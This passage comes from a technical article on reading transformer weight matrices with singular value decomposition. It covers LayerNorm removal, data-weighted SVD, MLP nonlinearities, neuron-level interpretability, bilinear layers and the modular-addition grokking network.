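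Some neurons have almost all their effect through the division. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B that write mostly along the unembedding matrix's singular vectors with the smallest singular values. These writes barely change any token's score directly, but they make the stream vector longer, so the division shrinks everything else and the model's predictions become less confident. In the example above, if the unembedding matrix used only the first coordinate, adding 6 to the second would likewise cut the score to a fifth.

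An analyst who discarded the smallest singular values of the unembedding matrix would miss these neurons. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that signals along the singular vectors with the smallest singular values, in both the embedding and unembedding matrices, also cause attention sinks. In an attention sink, heads direct much of their attention to one token, often the first.

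### GPT-2 without normalization

Normalization can complicate the reading of weights, and one option is to remove it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) describes doing this for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training. The cross-entropy loss rose by about 0.05, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, fell by 0.5%.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced s with its average, a fixed number, in one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adjust. Removing every step at once broke the model beyond repair. They also added a penalty that kept the vectors at different positions similar in size. For comparison, they trained copies that kept LayerNorm for the same number of steps. These are the losses on held-out text from OpenWebText,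 the collection used for the fine-tuning:

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

On the Pile, a more varied collection, loss without LayerNorm was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm, after sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText were removed. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a few sequences caused nearly all of the increase in the average. Further training did not eliminate the remaining difference in loss on ordinary text.

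In these models, one can fold the constant s into the next matrix along with the gain. The singular vectors of that matrix then read the stream with no hidden dependence on other directions, and the 49% error falls to zero. Deleting the three strongest confidence neurons of GPT-2 medium no longer has any effect either.

Removing LayerNorm makes only the new models easier to analyse, and these models adjusted to the change during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token was no longer unusually long, and the predictions were more confident than the original model's. A singular vector that tracks a mechanism in the model without LayerNorm therefore gives a good hypothesis about the original GPT-2, but the hypothesis still needs a causal test in the original model. The network is also still nonlinear without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, which uses gradients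 to estimate the result of a causal test, was no more accurate after the removal, so its errors probably come mainly from attention and the MLP layers.

### Singular values and actual effects

A singular value doesn't measure how far real inputs extend along v, so ranking directions by singular value can reverse their order by contribution to the output. Suppose one direction has σ = 10 and the readings along it have a typical size of 0.01, while another has σ = 1 and readings of typical size 2. The first contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the output, and the second contributes 1 × 2 = 2. The SVD ranks the first direction above the second, although the first contributes one twentieth as much.

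For a general matrix, let C be the average of xxᵀ over real inputs. The typical (root-mean-square) contribution of a term is then

σ√(vᵀCv)

RMSNorm doesn't make these contributions equal. Once its gain is folded into the weight matrix that follows, RMSNorm fixes the sum of the input's squared components along any full set of perpendicular directions, but one direction can account for much of that sum and another for almost none.

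The typical contribution can also mislead, because it can be large even when the input's component along v is nearly the same on every input. The term then adds a large, nearly constant vector and carries little information about the text. If the mean is subtracted from the inputs before computing C, the typical contribution measures only the part that varies.

Individual weights have the same problem. In a 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers measured how virtual weights affected the loss of a trained transformer. They found helpful and harmful weights of all sizes. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. Sorting connections by size would have missed some useful ones and highlighted others that had little effect on real data.

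### Small singular values in BERT, Pythia and Llama

Researchers have often treated small singular values as noise. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow tested this assumption in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024) by comparing trained matrices with random ones. They began with the language models BERT and Llama 3.1 8B and later added Pythia. They published the final version at NeurIPS 2025 as *Small Singular Values Matter*.

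Their baseline is a law that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967. In a large random matrix with independent entries, nearly all singular values fall within a range that depends only on the matrix's dimensions and the variance of its entries. For m rows, n columns and entries with standard deviation τ, the range is

τ(√n − √m) to τ(√n + √m), with n ≥ m

For a square matrix, the range of singular values expected from randomness starts at zero, so no singular value can fall below it. In BERT, an MLP layer's input matrix connects 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons, and the upper end of its range is three times the lower end. Training can therefore push this matrix's singular values above or below the range. Staats and colleagues treat values inside the range as consistent with randomness and values outside it as evidence of learning.

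BERT's MLP input matrices had outliers among both their largest and smallest singular values. The query matrices of BERT and Llama had many large outliers, while the attention output matrices had few and stayed closer to their random initialization.

Staats and colleagues also tested whether the entries of each singular vector followed a bell curve, as they would in a random matrix. The vectors with the largest and smallest singular values often did not. This test is less informative than the one on singular values because it depends on the coordinate axes. After folding the gains, one could randomly rotate the residual stream without changing the network's behaviour, and the entries of nearly every reading direction would then look random.

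Their next comparison doesn't have this weakness. They ran text through the models, computed C for the inputs to each matrix, and found its eigenvectors, which are the principal axes of the inputs. For each right singular vector, they took the largest dot product with these axes. In BERT, this overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the largest of the 768 dot products would typically be about 0.12. Vectors inside the random range showed no such overlap. In an early block of Llama, the vectors with the smallest singular values overlapped with the principal axes in every type of matrix except the attention output.

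The overlap shows that training aligned these singular vectors with the data, but not that they carry strong signals, because the measure counts matches with weak and strong axes equally. Staats and colleagues also did not subtract the mean when they computed C, so a strong axis may partly reflect a constant offset.

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size, then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth did the most damage to predictions on text from books. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values did progressively less damage. But in the MLP matrices, which have outliers among their small singular values, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

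A small singular value can matter in this way because training can reduce σ along a strong input direction, which lets weaker directions affect the neurons more. If the inputs remain strong enough along that direction, its term still contributes more than terms with larger singular values. Setting the singular value to zero also removes any constant offset the term provides, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the loss of the information the term carries. Like other deletions of whole groups, the test supports claims only about the subspace, not about the individual vectors.

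Staats and colleagues also found that the order of pruning and fine-tuning mattered when they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five random starts. When they fine-tuned first, the same removal caused a sharp drop in accuracy. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth could be the third most influential of the ten groups. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values, but fine-tuning after the removal may instead have repaired the damage. Testing this would require comparing the same removal in the pretrained and fine-tuned models, with no training afterwards.

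Removing singular values inside the random range can also harm a network. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks to classify images into ten categories, freezing the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached an accuracy of 53.5%, and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values amounting to 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network still reached about 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance because its later layers had learned to rely on details of the two random matrices. A match with the random baseline therefore suggests that training did not shape a matrix much, but the rest of the network may still depend on it.

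### Weighting the decomposition by the data

Instead of correcting the ranking afterwards, one can build the inputs into the decomposition. The ordinary truncated SVD minimizes the error in the entries of W. A data-weighted SVD looks for the low-rank matrix W′ that minimizes the average error in the output,

E‖(W − W′)x‖²

over real inputs x. *SVD-LLM* (2024), a compression method, does this in three steps. It runs sample text through the model and factors the resulting C as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix. It then computes the SVD of WL and keeps the largest terms. Finally, it multiplies the result by L⁻¹ to return to the original inputs. This works because the average output error equals the sum of squared entries of (W − W′)L, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies to WL.

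In the earlier example, W = diag(10, 1) and the readings have typical sizes of 0.01 and 2. If they are uncorrelated, L = diag(0.01, 2) and WL = diag(0.1, 2). The ordinary SVD keeps the first direction and loses 4 of the total squared output of 4.01, while the data-weighted SVD keeps the second and loses 0.01.

The data-weighted SVD also removes the ambiguity of the gain. Suppose the normalized vectors have uncorrelated coordinates of typical size 1. If the gain of (1, 4) is folded into the matrix, the matrix is diag(2, 4) and L is the identity. If the gain is kept separate, the matrix is diag(2, 1) and its inputs have sizes 1 and 4, so WL is still diag(2, 4). The writing directions of the data-weighted SVD are the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, which are the principal axes of the output, so moving a scaling between the inputs and the matrix doesn't affect them.

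*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out that the reading directions are no longer orthonormal after multiplication by L⁻¹. But the average product of any two different readings is zero on the sample inputs. This kind of separation is arguably better for describing a network, because it concerns the signals that actually occur.

Weighting the SVD by input data clearly helps compression. A model compressed by 60% with *SVD-LLM* could still write complete sentences, while with ASVD, the leading earlier method, it could no longer do so at 40%. But compression needs only a good subspace, and the data-weighted SVD still has most of the ordinary SVD's limits as a way to find mechanisms.

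In the pentagon, for example, if the five features are independent and equally common, C is a multiple of the identity plus a term for their shared mean. The five columns of W sum to zero, so that term has no effect, and the two singular values of WL are still equal. The weighting also doesn't help with a head's query matrix W_Q, because it adjusts only the input side and Λ acts on the output.

The weighting also makes the ranking depend on the sample. A direction with a reading of 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere has a typical (root-mean-square) reading of 0.1. At the same σ, it would rank below a direction whose reading is 0.2 on every token, even if the rare signal decided the output whenever it occurred. A small sample might not contain that signal.

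Finally, data-weighted SVD counts every error in a matrix's output equally, whether or not it affects later layers. In *FlexRank*, Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026) start with a data-weighted SVD of each layer to extract smaller networks from a large one. They report that this step alone doesn't produce good small networks, since it ignores the dependencies between layers. They also had to train the decomposed layers together to match the original network's output.

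## MLP layers, where the nonlinearity acts on single neurons

Weighting an SVD by the data accounts for the inputs that reach a matrix. In an MLP layer, however, a nonlinear function changes the first matrix's output before the second matrix reads it, and this step can contain the whole computation. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output:

W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ, W₂ = (1, 1)

The two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the network adds their values. These are 3 and 0 for x = 3, and 0 and 3 for x = −3, so the network outputs |x|. But W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so an analyst who multiplied the two matrices, as people do to get an attention head's OV matrix, would conclude that the layer does nothing.

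The separate SVDs don't show the absolute value either. Each matrix has one singular term, with σ = √2. W₁ writes along (0.71, −0.71) and W₂ reads along (0.71, 0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so only the ReLU connects them. Because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the output is the sum of a linear part, W₂W₁x/2, which is zero, and a part that takes the absolute value at each neuron, W₂|W₁x|/2, which equals |x|.

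Networks without nonlinearities are much easier to interpret using the SVD of their weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites earlier work that used the SVD to describe almost fully how deep linear networks learn hierarchies of concepts.

### Why the neuron axes matter

In an attention head without rotary position encoding, one can rotate the head's own space freely as long as the next matrix undoes the rotation. Doing the same to the two neurons, with a rotation of 45°, gives

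W₁ = (√2, 0)ᵀ, W₂ = (0, √2)

The first neuron now computes ReLU(√2x), which W₂ multiplies by zero, and the second neuron is always zero, so the network outputs 0 for every x. Yet the product W₂W₁, all the singular values, and the outer singular vectors (the v of W₁ and the u of W₂) are the same as before, so we cannot use them to distinguish a network that computes |x| from one that always outputs 0. The two networks differ in how their inner singular vectors are oriented relative to the neuron axes.

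In general, the only ways to change a ReLU layer's weights without changing its function are to reorder its neurons, or to multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. Neither changes the direction that any neuron reads or writes, but the rescaling changes the SVD of both weight matrices, much as it does for stacked attention heads.

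GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that rules out the rescaling. The gated neurons of Llama, Gemma and Qwen bring it back. A gated neuron adds

f(g·x)(p·x)w

to the stream, where g, p and w are its weights in the gate, up-projection and down-projection matrices. Multiplying p by any nonzero number and dividing w by it leaves this product unchanged, so the singular vectors of the up and down projections depend on an arbitrary split of scale.

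*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) expresses the effect of the nonlinearity in terms of the SVD. Let m(x) be the list of each neuron's value after f divided by its value before f. For ReLU, this is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If W₁ = UΣVᵀ and there are no biases, then

f(W₁x) = (m(x) ⊙ U)ΣVᵀx

where ⊙ multiplies each row of U by the matching entry of m(x). The left singular vectors are therefore only default outputs, and the input determines how much of each entry remains. In the |x| network, the vector (0.71, −0.71) becomes (0.71, 0) for positive x and (0, −0.71) for negative x. The note points out that this makes the explanation circular, because one has to run the nonlinear computation to find m(x).

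The nonlinearity also stops the terms from acting separately. Suppose one term gives two ReLU neurons the values (0.5, 0.5), and another gives them (1.5, −1.5). Their sum is (2, −1), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0). Passed through the ReLU separately, they would give (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0), which add up to (2, 0.5). The first term alone would activate the second neuron, but adding the second term makes its input negative, so it outputs zero. Deleting either term is still a valid causal test, but the effects of deleting each one alone need not add up to the effect of deleting both.

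Singular vectors in the residual stream, including those Millidge and Black labelled by hand, avoid the neuron axes, but the subspace they span is of little use here. GPT-2 medium's W₁ has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, so if it has full rank, its reading directions span the entire stream. The only information is in which directions the SVD picks, and it picks them by the length of the neuron pattern each one produces before the nonlinearity.

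### Detector-effector units in GPT-2

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, argue for reading MLP matrices by SVD anyway. They call each rank-one term a detector-effector unit. One singular vector, the detector, matches a pattern in the input, and the strength of the match controls how much of the other, the effector, the unit adds. Their measure of importance, subspace contribution analysis, estimates each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions. On the GPT-2 family, they report finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder. The method also avoids the approximation error of such a network, because its units come from the model's own weights.

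The two matrices of an MLP layer do not support this reading equally well. In W₁, the effector is a pattern over neurons, and the nonlinearity changes that pattern before anything reaches the stream. In W₂, the detector acts after the nonlinearity. If h is the list of neuron values, the layer's output (apart from its bias) is exactly

σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

and multiplying a term by a token's unembedding vector gives its direct contribution to that token's score, if one holds the final normalization constant. This works even in the |x| network. The detector of W₂ reads 0.71|x|, and the unit writes |x|. But the matrix alone doesn't reveal that the reading is an absolute value, since one first has to know what the neurons compute.

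Exactness does not favour singular vectors over other directions. For any full set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, … in the neuron space,

W₂ = (W₂q₁)q₁ᵀ + (W₂q₂)q₂ᵀ + …

If the q's are the neuron axes, each term is a column of W₂ multiplied by one neuron's value. Like an SVD, this decomposition is faithful to the weights and requires no training, and it takes less compute. Speed and fidelity are therefore good reasons to prefer either method to a sparse autoencoder, but they don't help an analyst choose between singular vectors and neurons.

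The choice of decomposition affects how many terms are needed to describe an event in the network. If a single neuron of GPT-2 medium is active, the neuron decomposition has one nonzero term, while the SVD can have up to 1,024. If the SVD's detectors are spread evenly over the 4,096 neurons, each reads only about 0.016 of the neuron's value, so no single detector would clearly show that the neuron had fired. The SVD would be the shorter description if many neurons usually rose and fell together along a few singular vectors. A high total contribution from a few units is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because such a unit could be writing a large offset that hardly varies, or the axis from common to rare tokens that often comes first in GPT-2.

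### Column blocks in Gemma-2-2B

Manvi and Tajreen compared attention directions and got better results from blocks of columns than from whole matrices. They ran the same test on the MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with 9,216 gated neurons each. They cut the down projection into blocks of columns, each containing the output weights of some of the neurons, and computed a separate SVD for each block. They then measured the share of the layer's actual output, in squared length, along each direction and subtracted the share for random directions. The table gives the averages for three choices of direction. The last column uses the output vectors of single neurons, chosen for their length.

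| Layer | SVD of column blocks | SVD of whole matrix | Longest single columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

In layer 12, a direction from the blocks captured eight times as much as one from the whole matrix. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that one global SVD poorly summarizes the matrix's local column structure.

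Most of this gap may come from the scoring, which again lets overlapping block directions count the same output several times. Each method supplies 36 directions by default, so the singular vectors of the whole matrix could not score more than 0.028 on average. At 0.015 each, they would together capture about 54% of the layer's output, a respectable result in a stream of 2,304 dimensions. The block directions' scores would add up to 4.4 times the whole output, so many of these directions could be near copies of one strong direction.

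A second test avoids this double counting. For each token, it takes the eight best directions and finds the combination that comes closest to the layer's output. In layer 12, with one direction per block, these combinations explained 0.48 more of the output than combinations from an equally large random set. Using up to 16 directions per block made almost no difference. But the test compared the blocks' directions only with a random set, so it doesn't show that column blocks do better than the whole matrix.

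The blocks also depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons, along with their weights in all three matrices, would put different neurons in each block without changing the model's behaviour. The SVD of the whole matrix would still return the same writing directions. By the standard of Yao and colleagues, the block directions therefore describe how the weights are stored as well as the function. The single columns are also a weak substitute for neurons, because rescaling a gated neuron can make its column any length.

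The most useful result for anyone reading isolated matrices is that the raw up-projection and value matrices failed the tests. Manvi and Tajreen had to replace each with an "effective" map that included the next step of the computation, and both replacements passed. For the up projection, they multiplied each neuron's row by the average value of its gate. For the value matrix, they fitted a linear map from the attention layer's input to the values after attention had mixed them.

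Including each neuron's average gate still leaves out how the gate varies with the input. In the |x| network, if positive and negative inputs are equally common, each neuron is active half the time and the average of m(x) is (0.5, 0.5). The effective map is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as the raw product. Averaging also gives the same value, 0.1, for a neuron whose gate is always 0.1 and one whose gate is 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest. The second neuron might carry a specific concept that would not be visible in the averaged matrix.

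Manvi and Tajreen also ran a causal test, adding each direction to the stream and comparing the change in the last token's output scores with the direction's token reading. In the MLP layers, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in layers 0 to 5, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. The high value in the last layer is nearly guaranteed, since only the last normalization and the unembedding matrix remain. In layers 0 to 5, a direction's token reading barely predicts its effect on the output.

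All 182 combinations of layer and matrix passed the test suite, but the thresholds were low. A correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test, and the first six layers did not have to pass it. Manvi and Tajreen set the thresholds themselves and relaxed some of them for the effective maps. Their program also tried several block sizes and maps, and kept the best trial that passed. Even with strict thresholds, the tests would measure only how much output lies along a direction, not whether the direction has an identifiable function.

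### Single neurons as units

Millidge and Black turned to singular vectors partly because single neurons in GPT-2 gave muddled word lists. Two influential studies from 2023 also found single neurons hard to interpret. In one, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The other, from OpenAI, could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that they reflect old models and weak tools.

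Cammarata's October 2026 essay, published at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons picking up new triggers by association during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

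Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Outside reactions were divided. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. His estimate does not necessarily conflict with the essay's, because one can know the job of nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together.

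Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts look less mixed when we consider what they write as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", a name that the automatic description of what activates it does not mention.

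This work for Anthropic tested its hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A single neuron is therefore often too small a unit to explain a whole mechanism, even if its own contribution is readable.

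Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

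In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give causal evidence that small groups of neurons affect a model's outputs. They traced which neurons mattered for particular outputs and found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. They also found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

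It is less clear how sparse the neurons are over a whole model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It is a mixture of experts, so each layer has many small MLPs and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Given only a neuron's written description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

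That experiment left one always-active expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it and calculated that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, though a better ranking would need only 12% for the same loss. The study then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

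An SVD of a typical MLP output matrix has at most a quarter as many terms as the layer has neurons, so a description of a token that uses 21.5% of the neurons is hardly shorter than a list of every singular term. Neurons may still be better units than singular vectors, but on this evidence the reason would be that each neuron is easier to explain.

If the neurons were readable, W₂ would also be a large version of the pentagon, with columns that have known meanings and far outnumber its singular vectors. There would be too many columns to avoid overlap in the residual stream, even if no neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

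Two results suggest that single neurons are not the right unit of analysis in every network. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) analysed all 3,072 neurons in the final MLP layer of GPT-2 small and found that only 27 formed a legible system, with functions such as suppressing wrong candidates and detecting structural boundaries. The knowledge that this system routes was entangled across the roughly 3,040 others. Millidge and Black similarly got muddled lists from GPT-2 medium. It remains unclear whether newer models are cleaner or researchers now have better tools.

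The other result comes from a network trained on a neuroscience task, in which it judges either the motion or the colour of a display depending on context. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a search for one subspace per judgement that, when set to zero, would damage that judgement and spare the other. The search tried subspaces formed from groups of single neurons, from perpendicular directions, and from directions at any angle. On an index of this separation, neurons and perpendicular directions stayed near zero at every size of subspace, while directions at any angle reached 0.28 with 15 dimensions. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so an SVD would miss the successful subspaces, as would an analysis of single neurons. Parameter decomposition also allows directions at any angle, but it requires training.

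### Bilinear layers

A different solution is to change the layer so that its weights describe the whole computation. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the function f. Neuron i has two reading directions, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a writing direction wᵢ, and the output is

y = (a₁·x)(b₁·x)w₁ + (a₂·x)(b₂·x)w₂ + …

The layer is still nonlinear, because it multiplies parts of the input with each other. But for any output direction u, one can collect all these products in a single symmetric matrix:

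u·y = xᵀBx, where B = ½ Σᵢ (u·wᵢ)(aᵢbᵢᵀ + bᵢaᵢᵀ)

The entries of B give the strength of every interaction between two input coordinates. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

u·y = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

The eigendecomposition of B gives the exact result for every input, without an average gate or a record of which neurons were active. It is close to an SVD, since the singular values of B are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For an input of unit norm, dropping terms changes the result by at most the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues.

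A single bilinear neuron with a = b = 1 computes x², which, like |x|, is the same for positive and negative inputs. Here B is the number 1, whereas the product of the matrices in the |x| network was 0. A more revealing case is a neuron with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), which computes x₁x₂. Its B has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The decomposition is

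x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Both sides are the same function, but one bilinear neuron can compute the left side and two can compute the right side. The function therefore determines B but not the neurons. This is the reverse of a ReLU layer, where the neurons are privileged and the singular vectors on their side of the matrix are not.

Still, the example shows that an exact decomposition may not be the most natural one. Most people would describe x₁x₂ as a test for two things happening together. The eigenvectors replace this with a difference of two squares, neither of which tests for both. Squaring also gives inputs along q and −q the same effect.

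Researchers have found interpretable low-rank structure in trained bilinear layers in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. A few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues can describe much of how a layer affects a chosen output. Researchers have used these eigenvectors to construct adversarial examples, detect overfitting, and identify small circuits in a language model from the weights alone. The adversarial examples are a useful check because they test whether an interpretation of the weights predicts the network's behavior on new inputs.

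Unlike a plain SVD, the method requires a model trained with bilinear layers. The popular gated models keep the function f, and deleting it would change what they compute. An analyst also has to choose u before there is a matrix B to decompose. For an image classifier, u can be the direction of one class's score, but in a language model the useful output directions are often among the things the analyst wants to find. Each u has its own B, so the eigenvectors may differ from one output to another.

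Orthogonality is also still a restriction. Suppose a layer squares the readings along the pentagon's five directions and adds them. Then B = 2.5·I, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid eigenvectors. This ambiguity comes from the function itself, because this one output is 2.5 times the squared length of x and treats all directions alike. If the five directions have slightly different weights, the eigenvectors become definite but still cannot match all five. *Weight-based Decomposition* adds that features derived from the weights may not activate sparsely, so many of them may be active on the same input.

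The exact description also covers only one layer. If a second bilinear layer takes the first layer's output as its input, the result contains products of four of the original input coordinates, and no single matrix can represent all their interactions. In a transformer, normalization between the layers also divides these products by the size of the residual stream.

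## Modular addition, an algorithm spread over several matrices

A single matrix can describe exactly how a bilinear layer multiplies two parts of its input. Ordinary transformers also multiply, but they do it between the weight matrices, in the attention step or the MLP's nonlinearity. The best-understood example is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm it learned, so we can compare the singular vectors of its weight matrices with a known mechanism.

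The network has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. It has no normalization, which avoids the complications of gains and division. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

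### Adding angles

The algorithm treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k from 1 to 56 (the frequency) and let w = 2πk/113. The number n then has the angle wn, and adding 113 to n turns the angle through k full circles, back to where it started. The remainder therefore needs no separate step. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.
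2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products into cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. The output weights compute cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc for every candidate answer c, and add up the results for all frequencies.

The score in step 3 is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. But this network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, and the correct answer scores 5.

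Nanda and colleagues found the last step in the product of the unembedding matrix and the MLP's output matrix, which maps neurons directly to answers. Ten directions in the space of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce this map with an error below 0.55% of its size. When they ran all pairs through the network, the neurons' activity along each direction closely matched cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. They then changed the network and measured its loss:

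| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not.

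The tests on all ten directions are evidence for the subspace they span, and the first ten singular vectors of the neuron-to-answer map would span nearly the same subspace. Evidence for dividing it further into five planes comes from the tests on single frequencies. Researchers also used these frequencies to track the algorithm as it formed during training, well before accuracy on new pairs improved. Barez and colleagues still consider grokking the setting where such progress measures have been demonstrated most completely.

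### Waves in the embedding

The SVD of the embedding matrix is a good place to start on this network. Suppose that the embedding writes the cosine and sine of one frequency along perpendicular unit vectors p and q in the stream, both with strength α. That part of the matrix is

α(p cosₖᵀ + q sinₖᵀ)

where cosₖ and sinₖ are the lists of cos wn and sin wn for the 113 numbers n. The two lists are perpendicular, and each has a squared length of 56.5. They therefore give two singular terms with the same singular value, α√56.5, or about 7.5α. If one plots the entries of the right singular vectors in numerical order, they form waves, and counting the peaks gives k.

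Because the two waves have equal singular values, the SVD determines only the plane they span, so cos(wn + φ) and sin(wn + φ) are an equally valid pair for any phase φ. The phase only changes which number sits at the top of the circle, which doesn't affect the algorithm. A trained circle is usually slightly elliptical, so software will return a definite phase, but that phase has no role in the addition. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the analyst treats each plane as one unit.

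The waves are evidence about the mechanism because they show that the network represents numbers as positions on circles, which someone looking at 128 separate coordinates might never notice. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that embeddings usually form a circle in the plane of their first two principal components. Principal component analysis is an SVD of the embeddings after subtracting their average, and the subtraction doesn't affect the waves, which average to zero.

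Singular vectors are harder to interpret when different frequencies have nearly equal singular values, because each vector can then mix directions from two circles. *Some thoughts on Grokking* notes that a network can generalize without a perfect circle in its first two components, because the structure may be spread over many components at different frequencies.

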